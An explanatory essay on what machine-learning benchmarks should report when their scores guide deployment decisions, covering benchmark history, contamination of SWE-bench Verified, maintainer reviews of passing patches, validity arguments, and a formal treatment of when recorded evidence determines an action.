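# What machine-learning benchmarks should report when their scores guide deployment

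## How a benchmark score becomes a reason to deploy

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test. Someone publishes a task and data, other people build models for the task, and each model gets a score for how well it performs. Researchers have compared methods this way since the late 1980s, on problems from speech recognition to protein structure.

People also act on benchmark scores. A company buys the coding model with the highest score. A laboratory takes the compounds that a model rates as safest and sends them to a more expensive test. These decisions can depend on facts that the benchmark didn't record. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) therefore proposes that benchmarks used this way should come with a report on which decisions their results can support and which they leave open.

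### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) identify four components of a benchmark: a learning problem (what the model has to predict), a standard dataset split into training and test parts, a metric that turns predictions into a score, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score.

MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, has all four in a simple form. The task is to identify the handwritten digit in a small image. The dataset has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The metric is the percentage of test images that the model misclassifies. The leaderboard was a table that Yann LeCun, one of the benchmark's creators, kept on his personal website. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reprints the February 1999 version, in which a plain linear classifier had 12.0% error and the best neural network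 0.7%. Current methods have about 0.13% error, and researchers now consider the benchmark too easy.

The split between training and test data matters because a model can memorise its training examples, which makes a good score on them nearly worthless as a guide to anything else. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the whole method to this split: anything goes on the training set, and models are ranked on the test set.

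### From buying computers to funding research

The first benchmarks helped people decide which computer to buy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes buyers running the same program on several machines to compare them. *More than Marketing?* (2024) also traces the practice to a growing hardware market.

Machine learning's benchmarks grew out of a different decision, whether to keep funding research. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, recounts the history. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing people in speech recognition to mad inventors. Their typical project, he wrote, "has been an experience, not an experiment". The letter scared most American companies and academics away from the general problem for years. Jelinek's group at IBM carried on, and answered Pierce by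 using an automatic metric to compare algorithms on fixed training and test material.

In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and adopted the idea. Whole research groups now competed on the same data. Barocas and colleagues add that Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to make the datasets. An early one was TIMIT, about five hours of speech from 630 people who each read ten sentences.

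Liberman thinks DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the money would not go on glamour and deceit. Researchers grumbled that the constant tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the shared task also had other uses. Newcomers could join in because the problem and the data were already prepared, and funders could watch small improvements add up. According to the computational linguist Kenneth Church, people who had objected to a test twice a year ended up testing themselves every hour. The arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework, and today's benchmarks descend from it.

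Wayne only needed scores to improve when the methods did. A programme manager who wants to know whether the field is progressing doesn't need to know whether a given error rate is low enough for some product. Rankings of models also tend to hold up from one dataset to the next, rather better than the scores themselves do. Problems start when someone decides about a product using a score that was good enough for tracking progress.

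### What a score estimates

The number on a leaderboard is usually an average over the test set. Statisticians call it the empirical error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $n$ is the number of test examples, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's answer. On MNIST the penalty is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, so the average penalty is the share of digits the model gets wrong.

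Nobody cares about those 10,000 images as such. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average penalty on new examples from the same source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

Computing a model's expected error directly would take infinitely many examples, so researchers use the empirical error as an estimate. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this estimate is sound if the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

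It is hard to keep a benchmark independent of the models it tests when they train on much of the internet. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given an issue description and the project's code, and must write a patch that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and it became a standard entry in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then stopped using it. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the reference solution, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a snippet of the task description. Such a model's score partly reflects what it saw in training, which will not have included a buyer's own bugs.

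A milder breach is to tune models repeatedly against a public test set. The statistical rule, as Hardt puts it, is to lock the test set in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online for anyone to download. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this reuse does not always spoil the estimate, though it can make the error bounds much wider.

The NIST data used to build MNIST failed the one-distribution condition, because the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators fixed this by shuffling the two groups together before splitting them again. The resulting error estimate applies to a mixture of census staff and students, and other people's handwriting may be harder or easier. TIMIT is more limited still. Its speakers were mostly Texas Instruments employees, 70% were men, and about 92% were white. Each speaker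 also contributed ten sentences, which are not independent draws. An expected error always applies to a particular population, and unless someone has planned otherwise, that is whichever population was convenient to sample.

The number of test examples a benchmark needs depends on how close the scores being compared are. The best entry on the 1999 leaderboard had an error rate of 0.7% on 10,000 images, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.16 percentage points, so it and the runners-up, at 0.8%, were within each other's margins. For a model that solves 80% of 500 coding problems, the margin is about ±3.5 points.

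### From the score to the action

If all three conditions hold, we know, within a margin, how often a model errs on the benchmark's task. For some decisions, that is nearly enough. A post office whose mail looked just like the test digits could take its expected sorting error rate from the table. But for most people deciding whether to deploy a model, buy one or advance a compound, the right action depends on something the benchmark did not measure about each candidate (the patch, compound, model or whatever else the decision concerns). Freiesleben and Zezulka, drawing on the theory of psychological tests, hold that any inference from what was measured to what matters for the decision needs its own assumptions.

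Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations, for example, used a relatively careful benchmark. In October 2006 the company offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how many stars, from one to five, a subscriber would give a film. It released roughly 100 million ratings and kept about three million more secret. The metric was the root mean squared error, which *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains loosely as the average error. A prediction of three stars is off by one if the subscriber gave the film four. Netflix used half of the secret ratings for a running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner, so nobody could tune a model to the ratings that decided the prize. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams submitted 44,014 entries.

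Netflix never put the winning ensemble into production. Amatriain, writing from inside the company, says this was because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort and because Netflix had by then moved on from predicting ratings.

The second reason is more relevant here. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes what Netflix had to decide once it streamed films. A typical member looks over 10 to 20 titles, loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, and may then leave, so Netflix had to fill one or two screens with titles that included something the member would play. A star rating records what a person thinks of a film after watching it, but someone who gives a long documentary five stars may not want to watch one on a weeknight. Ratings were more useful when Netflix mailed DVDs, because a rating was then the main sign that a member had watched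 the disc. Netflix still used some of the contest's algorithms to predict ratings in 2015, but a lower error on ratings was no longer a good reason to change what it showed members.

A software team wants to know how many of a coding model's patches it could accept, but SWE-bench Verified records only whether a patch passes the tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of these patches had poor style, and others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the bug.

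Maintainers can be strict, so METR mixed in human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, and METR scaled each model's acceptance rate accordingly. The automated score was still about 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate on average. That figure assumes that maintainers would also reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked a small sample of failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them, so the 24-point figure may be somewhat too high. The finding about passing patches does not depend on this assumption.

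It has other limits. The models had one attempt each and couldn't respond to a reviewer, as a human contributor could, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Today's models may do much better. But when two patches both pass and a maintainer would merge only one, the benchmark records the same result for both, so measuring the pass rate more precisely can't distinguish them.

A different measurement can separate them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding benchmark designed to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by maintainers, that covers criteria including style and the project's own conventions. The rubric still only approximates the maintainer's judgment, though much more closely than the tests alone, and it took time to write.

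### Why better error bars are not enough

One might hope to get by with the old measurements and a more honest account of their uncertainty. Two standard tools provide one.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among the compounds to which it gives a 70% chance of being toxic, for example, about 70% are toxic. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it does not show which compounds in the group are toxic.

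Conformal prediction replaces a single guess with a range (or a set of possible labels) that should contain the true value at a rate chosen in advance, such as 95%. It sets the width from the model's errors on separate cases with known answers, and the rate holds on average for new cases that resemble them.

Both tools concern the quantity they were fitted to. Mansouri and Arai built a simulation in which a deployment quantity depended partly on something the benchmark did not measure. Conformal ranges fitted on the benchmark contained 94.98% of the true benchmark values but only 10.07% of the deployment values. The size of that drop depends on the simulation's setup, but nothing in the method prevents such a drop.

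### What the report would state

Mansouri and Arai want benchmarks that guide deployment to report four things along with their scores. A decision about AI-written patches can serve as the example.

1. The action that the score should support. "Use this model for coding" is too vague; "merge this patch without a human review" would do.
2. The evidence for that action, meaning everything that the benchmark records about each candidate. For SWE-bench Verified, read strictly, this is whether the patch passed.
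3. The share of candidates for which this evidence already settles the action. A pass settles it for no patch, since maintainers would merge some passing patches and refuse others.
4. The cost of settling the rest: which further measurements it would take, and what they would cost. Here that might be a maintainer's time to read each patch that passed.

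## The action a score is meant to support

Nobody can judge whether evidence is good enough without knowing what it has to be good enough for, so the action comes first on the list. Mansouri and Arai write it as a function:

$$D: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{A}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of candidates, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of things someone might do with a candidate, and $D(s)$ is what the facts about candidate $s$ call for. For the coding patches, the possible actions are "merge" and "send back". Often the right action turns on one quantity and a threshold:

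$$D_\tau(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Y_\star(s) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one of their experiments, $Y_\star$ is a material's band gap (roughly, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current), and a material qualifies if its gap is above 1.0 electronvolt. $Y_\star$ is the reference value, not a benchmarked model's estimate, so $D$ describes the right decision, which someone with poor evidence may fail to make.

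People often state a capability, a ranking or a prediction instead of an action. "This model can reason about law" doesn't specify who should do what with the model. "Model A beats model B" can be true when both models are too poor to use. "This compound is 70% likely to be toxic" can lead to different decisions. A chemist with thousands of other compounds will drop it, while one who has no other lead against a fatal disease may well pay for another test.

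### From "good at triage" to an action

Suppose a doctors' practice gets several hundred patient messages a day, and a vendor offers it a model that is "good at triage", meaning that it did well on a benchmark of written cases. The practice first has to decide who would do what. For example, the duty nurse might decide, for each message, whether to phone the patient today or leave the message in the ordinary queue. The practice also has to decide which patients should get a call, such as those who will need treatment within 24 hours.

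The nurse can't see who will need treatment. She has only the model's probability, $p$, and where she should draw the line depends on how bad each kind of error is. Write $C_{FP}$ for the cost of phoning someone who could have waited and $C_{FN}$ for the cost of leaving someone who couldn't. Phoning then costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average and not phoning costs $p\,C_{FN}$, so she should phone when

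$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If missing an urgent patient is 19 times as bad as making a needless call, and the model's probabilities are calibrated, the cutoff is 5%. This cutoff is a rule for deciding whom to call on incomplete evidence, and it is easy to confuse with the 24-hour threshold, which defines which patients need a call.

The claim that a model is "good at triage" has become the rule that the duty nurse phones every patient whom the model rates as more than 5% likely to need treatment within 24 hours. Someone could test that rule and find that it is a bad idea. Medical researchers weigh errors in much this way when they calculate a model's net benefit. Evaluation Cards, a proposed reporting format, have a field called "decision linkage".

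Benchmarks should also report the version of the model. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of 13 providers and finds none that fully connects a published safety evaluation to the system customers are using.

### Deciding about items and choosing a model

Before the nurse can decide about messages, someone at the practice has to decide which model to license. Both decisions are deployment actions, but they need different evidence. If the practice is certain to license one of the models, and they all cost the same, a ranking on its own task is enough. If it might license none, it also needs to know how well the best one does the job.

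Ranking models by benchmark error can give a different order from ranking them by how many decisions about individual items the evidence settles. Mansouri and Arai simulated five models and examined the 100 candidates each rated highest. For the model with the lowest benchmark error, the evidence settled the action for only 6 of the 100. For a model with a higher error, it settled the action for all 100, because that model covered the quantity that mattered in deployment. They designed the simulation so that this could happen, so it doesn't show how often the two rankings differ in practice.

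### The argument from a score to a decision

Educational testers have long faced a similar problem, since an exam score may decide who gets a university place. One of them, Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score or do with it, and not of the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt his approach to benchmarks. In their notation, a measurement $M$ on a set of models $F$ supports an inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$:

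$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

An evaluator first states the inference exactly, then lists the conditions under which it would hold and gathers evidence for and against each. Usually some conditions are only partly met, so the evaluator narrows the inference to what the evidence supports and repeats the process.

Freiesleben and Zezulka work through five inferences:

| Inference | What someone concludes | What has to hold |
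|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score the same on new data from the benchmark's source | The test data are independent of the model, come from one distribution, and are plentiful |
| Extrapolation | It would score the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and one metric is informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It is this good at the task itself, such as classifying images | The benchmark's problem, data and metric all fit the task |
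| Predictability | No model could do better | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful, and they include the relevant features |
| Decision | Someone should follow a certain rule for acting on the score | The rule reflects utility, is fair across subgroups, and has no harmful systemic effects |

ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, is an example of this narrowing. Freiesleben and Zezulka keep the claim about how models rank on it but drop the one about their error rates. The best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, but when researchers rebuilt the test set by the original recipe, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The metric also allowed five guesses per picture, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. The order of the models held up on both the rebuilt set and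 other image benchmarks.

The predictability inference concerns the thing being predicted more than the models. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used a long-running survey to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best of 160 submissions reached only 0.23, even on the easiest outcome. The low scores may partly reflect limits in the data. The survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and later interviews turned up facts it had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, rather than that lives are unpredictable. The distinction matters to a buyer deciding whether to wait for a better model or pay for better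 measurements.

The decision inference is the one that leads to an action. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, ranks decisions and their implications as the most important inferences of all, and recommends testing the shakiest assumptions first. For the nurse's rule, the three conditions would look something like this:

- **Utility.** The 5% cutoff has to match what the errors really cost the practice and its patients. If needless calls keep the nurse from urgent ones, they cost more than the practice first thought.
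- **Fairness.** If the model underrates messages from people writing in a second language, those patients will suffer most of the misses, even if the overall miss rate looks fine.
- **Systemic effects.** Patients may learn that mentioning chest pain gets them a call. After a year the messages would no longer resemble the ones in the benchmark. Kane's comparison here is with other possible rules, so the practice would also have to ask how patients game the present system.

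Mansouri and Arai's framework handles utility, since costs can enter it directly. It handles the other two less well. The share of decisions that the evidence settles is an average over all candidates, so a high share can hide a small group for whom the evidence settles nothing. Reporting the share for each group would fix that. Systemic effects are harder to fit in, because $D$ assigns an action to each candidate separately, and these effects come from applying a rule to everyone.

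Some testing scholars don't think validity should cover decisions about using a score. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it, which need different methods. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Freiesleben and Zezulka also hold that a sound interpretation doesn't by itself justify a use. On either view, someone has to defend the action separately.

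### Sound studies that do not connect

All this assumes that the inferences form a chain. In practice, a developer runs the benchmark, somebody else studies the product, and a buyer combines the results. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows how that can go wrong even if every study is sound.

Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark's legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from a product that does its own searching. These results don't show that a law firm can safely use the reviewed memos, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the review study didn't count omissions. If the product overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in each memo, a fifth of the memos will still be defective after review.

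Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. An evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, later found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds's remedy is to compare neighbouring studies on five points: the system, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome, and the period. Where they differ, someone owes evidence to bridge the gap. But studies can match on all five and still mislead. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $Q$ whether its draft is faulty, and $Z$ whether the memo is still faulty after review. Then

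$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_q P(Z \mid Q=q, B)\, P(Q=q \mid B)$$

A study of reviewers usually yields $P(Z \mid Q)$, an average over systems, whereas the formula needs $P(Z \mid Q, B)$. In an invented example, a high-scoring system produces 10 faulty drafts out of 100 and a low-scoring system produces 40. The high scorer's faults are subtle omissions, and reviewers catch only 5 of them. The low scorer's faults are fake citations, and reviewers catch all 40. The overall catch rate is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts that reviewers will miss 1 faulty memo from the high scorer and 4 from the low scorer. They actually miss 5 and 0, so a buyer who relied on the average would choose the wrong system.

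Reynolds also works through a full case. An employment-law group in Ontario wants a product to draft memos, which a lawyer will review line by line, on two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The firm tests 200 past requests of each kind, once with ordinary search results and once with irrelevant cases slipped in. It will authorise a use only if it can be 95% confident that under 3% of reviewed memos have a substantive defect, and if no reviewed memo contains a citation that leads nowhere. Reynolds made up the results to show how the audit works:

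| Request and search results | Faulty drafts | Faulty after review | 95% bound on final fault rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Defeated |

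The model's benchmark score doesn't affect these verdicts. The firm tested one product, so the score is the same for all 400 requests and can't help predict which ones will go wrong. The firm's own study replaces the benchmark, though the benchmark might have helped it decide which products to try. Even the supported row doesn't settle whether to go ahead, because the firm chose the 3% itself and still has to compare this use with the alternatives, such as having no assistant or using the product only to suggest searches.

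Reynolds grants that Kane's framework already allows for all of this, and offers the audit as a way to make the checks routine. The audit takes a lot of work, though a firm can do a lighter version if it claims less. An evaluator can make a failing claim pass by narrowing it, but this is harder if the claim is written down before the results are seen.

### Evidence about models and claims about deployments

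A similar gap appears in work on alignment, which concerns whether AI systems behave as people intend. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, want every alignment claim to name the level at which someone collected the evidence. They distinguish four:

- the model, meaning what training put into it;
- the response, meaning its output for a fixed input;
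- the interaction, meaning how it behaves over a whole conversation;
- the deployment, meaning the complete system inside an organisation's workflow and oversight.

Two clinics could use the same model in systems that behave differently. One might pass a question about drug interactions straight to the model, while the other has the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it answers. Because the model is the same in both clinics, testing it alone could not reveal the difference between their systems.

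To see what existing benchmarks cover, two outside coders rated ten alignment benchmarks, plus a benchmark of AI judges as a control, on eight properties of interaction and deployment. A rating of 0 meant that the benchmark didn't measure the property, and 2 meant that it measured it explicitly. Five more benchmarks were added to address concern that the sample was small, bringing the total to 16. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 ratings, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

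None of the 16 benchmarks measured verification support, or whether the system helps users check its answers. Only τ-bench scored as high as 1 for measuring whether users can steer how the model works. Four benchmarks focused on interaction, but on different parts of it. For example, CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, and τ-bench tests whether an agent follows policies while it uses tools. Realistic data didn't guarantee coverage of interaction either. WildBench takes its tasks from over a million real chat logs but grades a single response to each.

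The count of zero depends a little on strict coding. One coder gave HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, a 1 for its explanation metrics, but the final rating was 0 because those metrics serve researchers, not users. Vishwarupe and colleagues also chose the eight properties themselves, and acknowledge that another research tradition would have chosen different ones. Still, a company that says its product helps users catch mistakes can't cite any of these 16 scores as evidence.

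They then ran three models with four system prompts each, producing 180 transcripts. On underspecified questions, a system prompt telling the model to state its assumptions and give ways to check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with every prompt. Each average rests on only 12 transcripts, and although the coders didn't see the prompts, they could probably have guessed some of them from the replies. But the difference between the two models is large, and testing them with only the plain prompt would have missed it.

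Vishwarupe and colleagues add that evidence from a lower level gives an upper bound for claims at a higher one. If they mean performance, their experiment contradicts this, since Claude did far better with the right prompt than with the plain one. A bare model's score can underestimate how well a deployment will perform, as well as overestimate it.

Evaluators can bring a test closer to deployment by changing one condition at a time. The audit in *Operational Alignment* uses matched pairs of cases to find which conditions make a model break a rule. The cases in each pair share the facts relevant to the rule but differ in one realistic condition. The audit reports results for a named configuration instead of one overall score.

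### Where the action is hard to state

Benchmark developers can't know how bad each error is for every user. Suppose a second practice is so short of staff that a missed patient is only 3 times as bad as a needless call. Its cutoff is 25%, so a patient rated at 10% gets a call from the first practice but not from the second. The benchmark can still use the same action for both. If the evidence settles that a patient needs treatment within 24 hours, both practices will phone, however they weigh the errors. The weighting matters only for patients whom the evidence leaves in doubt, and for them a benchmark can report results for a range of ratios. Mansouri and Arai count both errors equally in their main results but also vary the ratio from 1:10 to 10:1, which would cover the second practice but not the first. A practice that phones only people who need treatment within six hours disagrees about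 which facts justify a call, so it has a different $D$ and needs its own report.

Actions that depend on human review are harder to support with a score, because the evaluation must also measure how the reviewer behaves. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes preparing for this with context specification, which means asking the people involved what matters to them and turning their answers into named things that an evaluation can observe. In its hypothetical example, a rail operator uses a hiring tool to rank applicants for safety-critical control jobs. Staff may accept, override or escalate a ranking, but they are short of time and have started to trust the top names by default. The resulting brief lists these decision points and what nobody yet knows, such as how often staff override the tool and whether anyone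 records the overrides.

An evaluator can't answer those questions by testing the ranking model alone, or by multiplying its error rate by a standard figure for human review, because the effect of review can vary with the task. In Reynolds's invented case, the same review procedure cuts faulty memos from 38 to 1 on termination clauses but only from 52 to 18 on notice periods. If the action is "shortlist whomever the reviewer approves", the evidence has to include what happens after the review.

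Some evaluations shouldn't have to support a launch. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test on one debugging task. The test can show developers a weakness to fix, but whether that weakness should delay a release depends on how often users run into it and how much harm it does. The paper also says that a model used to screen ideas only has to separate the promising ones from the hopeless ones, while a model used to justify a launch has to estimate the size of the benefits and harms.

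One could extend $D$ to cover development, with "work on this" and "leave it" as the actions, and the evidence for those actions would often be easy to gather. But buyers also see developers' scores. SWE-bench Verified scores appeared in launch announcements, where buyers could take them as a reason to buy. If a score is only meant to help developers, its publisher can say so in one line.

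## The evidence map and what it cannot tell apart

Once a publisher has stated the action, someone has to check whether the benchmark's records are enough to choose it. Mansouri and Arai write those records as a second function, the evidence map:

$$E: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{Z}$$

For each candidate $s$, $E(s)$ is everything the benchmark records about it, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of possible records. Candidates with the same record form an evidence group (a fiber of $E$). If every member of a group requires the same action, the evidence determines that action. A group is mixed if two of its members require different actions.

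### Eight patches

Suppose a benchmark records two things about a coding patch: whether it passes the tests, and whether it changes one file or several. It doesn't record whether the patch breaks code elsewhere in the project. Here are eight invented patches, with what a maintainer ought to do with each:

| Patch | Tests | Files changed | Breaks other code (not recorded) | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
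| 1 | pass | one | no | merge |
| 2 | pass | one | no | merge |
| 3 | pass | one | no | merge |
| 4 | pass | several | no | merge |
| 5 | pass | several | yes | send back |
| 6 | pass | several | yes | send back |
| 7 | fail | one | no | send back |
| 8 | fail | several | yes | send back |

Patches 1, 2 and 3 have the same record, and the maintainer should merge all three, so the evidence settles what to do with them. Patches 4, 5 and 6 also share a record, but the maintainer should merge 4 and send back 5 and 6, so that group is mixed. Patches 7 and 8 are each the only patch in their group.

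A mixed group proves that something is missing from the record. If a group is unmixed, we know only that the finite list contains no counterexample. A group with one member can't be mixed, so it is weak evidence about the next patch with the same record. For example, if the benchmark also recorded a serial number, every patch would have its own group. The evidence would then settle all eight actions but tell us nothing about a ninth patch.

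The answer also depends on what counts as evidence. Read strictly, SWE-bench Verified records only whether a patch passed. But the text of the patch is also available, and if $E$ includes it, two patches for the same issue share a group only when they are identical. The evidence then determines the action, but a maintainer still has to read the patch to find out what the action is, which is the work the benchmark was supposed to save. Similarly, a compound's chemical structure may well determine whether it is toxic even if nobody can work out the answer. When the evidence determines the action, a correct rule exists, but someone still has to find it. A report that leaves $E$ vague can confuse the existence of a correct rule with having found one.

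Exact matching is also a poor way to group numerical predictions. Two materials will rarely have the same predicted energy to six decimal places, so nearly every material would be in its own group. Mansouri and Arai's audit tool, *BenchCert*, on the GitHub account E-zClap, takes a table like the one above, with some columns marked as evidence and one as the action, and offers four rules for grouping the rows. It can match records exactly, sort numbers into bins, compare each candidate with its nearest neighbours, or compare it with everything inside an error margin. Because the user has to choose the rule, a report should state which one was used.

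### When the evidence determines the action

The central result is short. The evidence determines the action exactly when $D$ is constant on every evidence group. "Determines" means that there is a rule $\varphi$, from records to actions, that gets every candidate right:

$$D = \varphi \circ E, \quad \text{that is,} \quad D(s) = \varphi(E(s)) \text{ for every } s$$

To prove it, suppose first that such a rule exists, and take any two candidates $s_0$ and $s_1$ with the same record. Then

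$$D(s_0) = \varphi(E(s_0)) = \varphi(E(s_1)) = D(s_1)$$

so they call for the same action, and no group is mixed.

Now suppose no group is mixed. For each record $z$ that occurs, we pick any candidate $s_z$ with that record and define $\varphi(z) = D(s_z)$. It doesn't matter which candidate we pick, because all candidates with the same record call for the same action. Any candidate $s$ with record $z$ then satisfies $\varphi(E(s)) = D(s_z) = D(s)$, so the rule is right about every candidate.

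For the eight patches, the rule can correctly assign "merge" to a passing patch that changes one file and "send back" to any patch that fails. It can't assign a correct action to every passing patch that changes several files, because "merge" is wrong for patch 5 and "send back" is wrong for patch 4. An auditor can therefore refute the claim that a benchmark supports an action with just two candidates that have the same evidence but need different actions.

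### Better statistics and better evidence

A more complex score computed from the same data cannot separate the cases in a mixed group. For example, a confidence score based on the test result and the number of files would be the same for patches 4, 5 and 6, because they have the same inputs.

In general, let $T = h(E)$ be any statistic computed from the recorded evidence alone. If some rule $\psi$ based on $T$ always gave the right action, we would have

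$$D = \psi \circ T = \psi \circ h \circ E$$

and $\psi \circ h$ would be a correct rule based on $E$. We have just seen that a mixed group rules that out.

This holds even if someone fits $h$ to thousands of past patches and the maintainers' verdicts on them. No amount of fitting will pick out patch 4, but it might show that a third of passing multi-file patches deserve merging. The project could then send them all back and be wrong one time in three, rather than merge them all and be wrong two times in three.

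The argument applies only to statistics computed from $E$. A confidence score that a model computes from the patch's text uses more than the two recorded columns, so it is new evidence and might distinguish 4 from 5. Before dismissing an uncertainty estimate on these grounds, one has to check what it was computed from.

A new measurement can repair a mixed group. If $U$ is the result of running the project's complete test suite, the enlarged evidence is

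$$E_U(s) = (E(s), U(s))$$

and it separates patch 4, which breaks nothing, from 5 and 6. Adding a measurement can split groups but never joins them, so on a fixed list it can't reduce the number of candidates whose action the evidence settles.

A trusted constraint can do the same without measuring anything. Suppose the project's server refuses patches that break other code. Patches 5, 6 and 8 then never reach the maintainer, and patch 4 is the only passing multi-file patch left. The maintainer can merge it based on the original two columns. But if the server has a bug, bad patches will arrive with the same record as good ones, and the maintainer will merge them too.

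### Older versions of the idea

None of this mathematics is new. Mansouri and Arai say the proof follows from "the standard quotient argument" and link it to three older bodies of work on what can be determined from data.

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", meaning the replacement of many observations with a few numbers that keep the relevant information. He called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds anything about the quantity of interest. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the count of heads is sufficient for estimating its bias, because the 120 possible sequences with seven heads are equally likely whatever the bias is. Fisher used the term isostatistical region for a set of samples that have the same values for all the chosen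 statistics, which is an evidence group whose members are samples.

Sufficiency depends on the question, as the evidence for an action does. If someone has bet on the last toss, the same 120 sequences form a mixed group, since 84 end in heads and 36 in tails. Fisher noticed such disputes among statisticians. In tables of smallpox recoveries, one school treated the proportion of vaccinated patients as relevant to the inquiry, while others dismissed it.

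However, a statistician who summarises a sample badly can usually go back to the sample, but when a benchmark leaves something out, there may be no data to go back to because nobody took the measurement. Another difference is that Fisher's criterion is about probability distributions, whereas $D = \varphi \circ E$ requires the right action every time.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision. He defined an experiment as having one probability distribution of outcomes for each possible state of the world, and running it means observing a draw from the distribution for the true state. He used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment $\alpha$ is more informative than $\beta$ if, for every set of actions and losses, a person with $\alpha$'s result can match the losses attainable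 with $\beta$'s.

He compared this with another definition, in which experiment $\alpha$ is sufficient for $\beta$ if someone can take $\alpha$'s outcome, add randomness that doesn't depend on the true state, and get an outcome distributed like $\beta$'s. Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, but he could prove the converse only when there are two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

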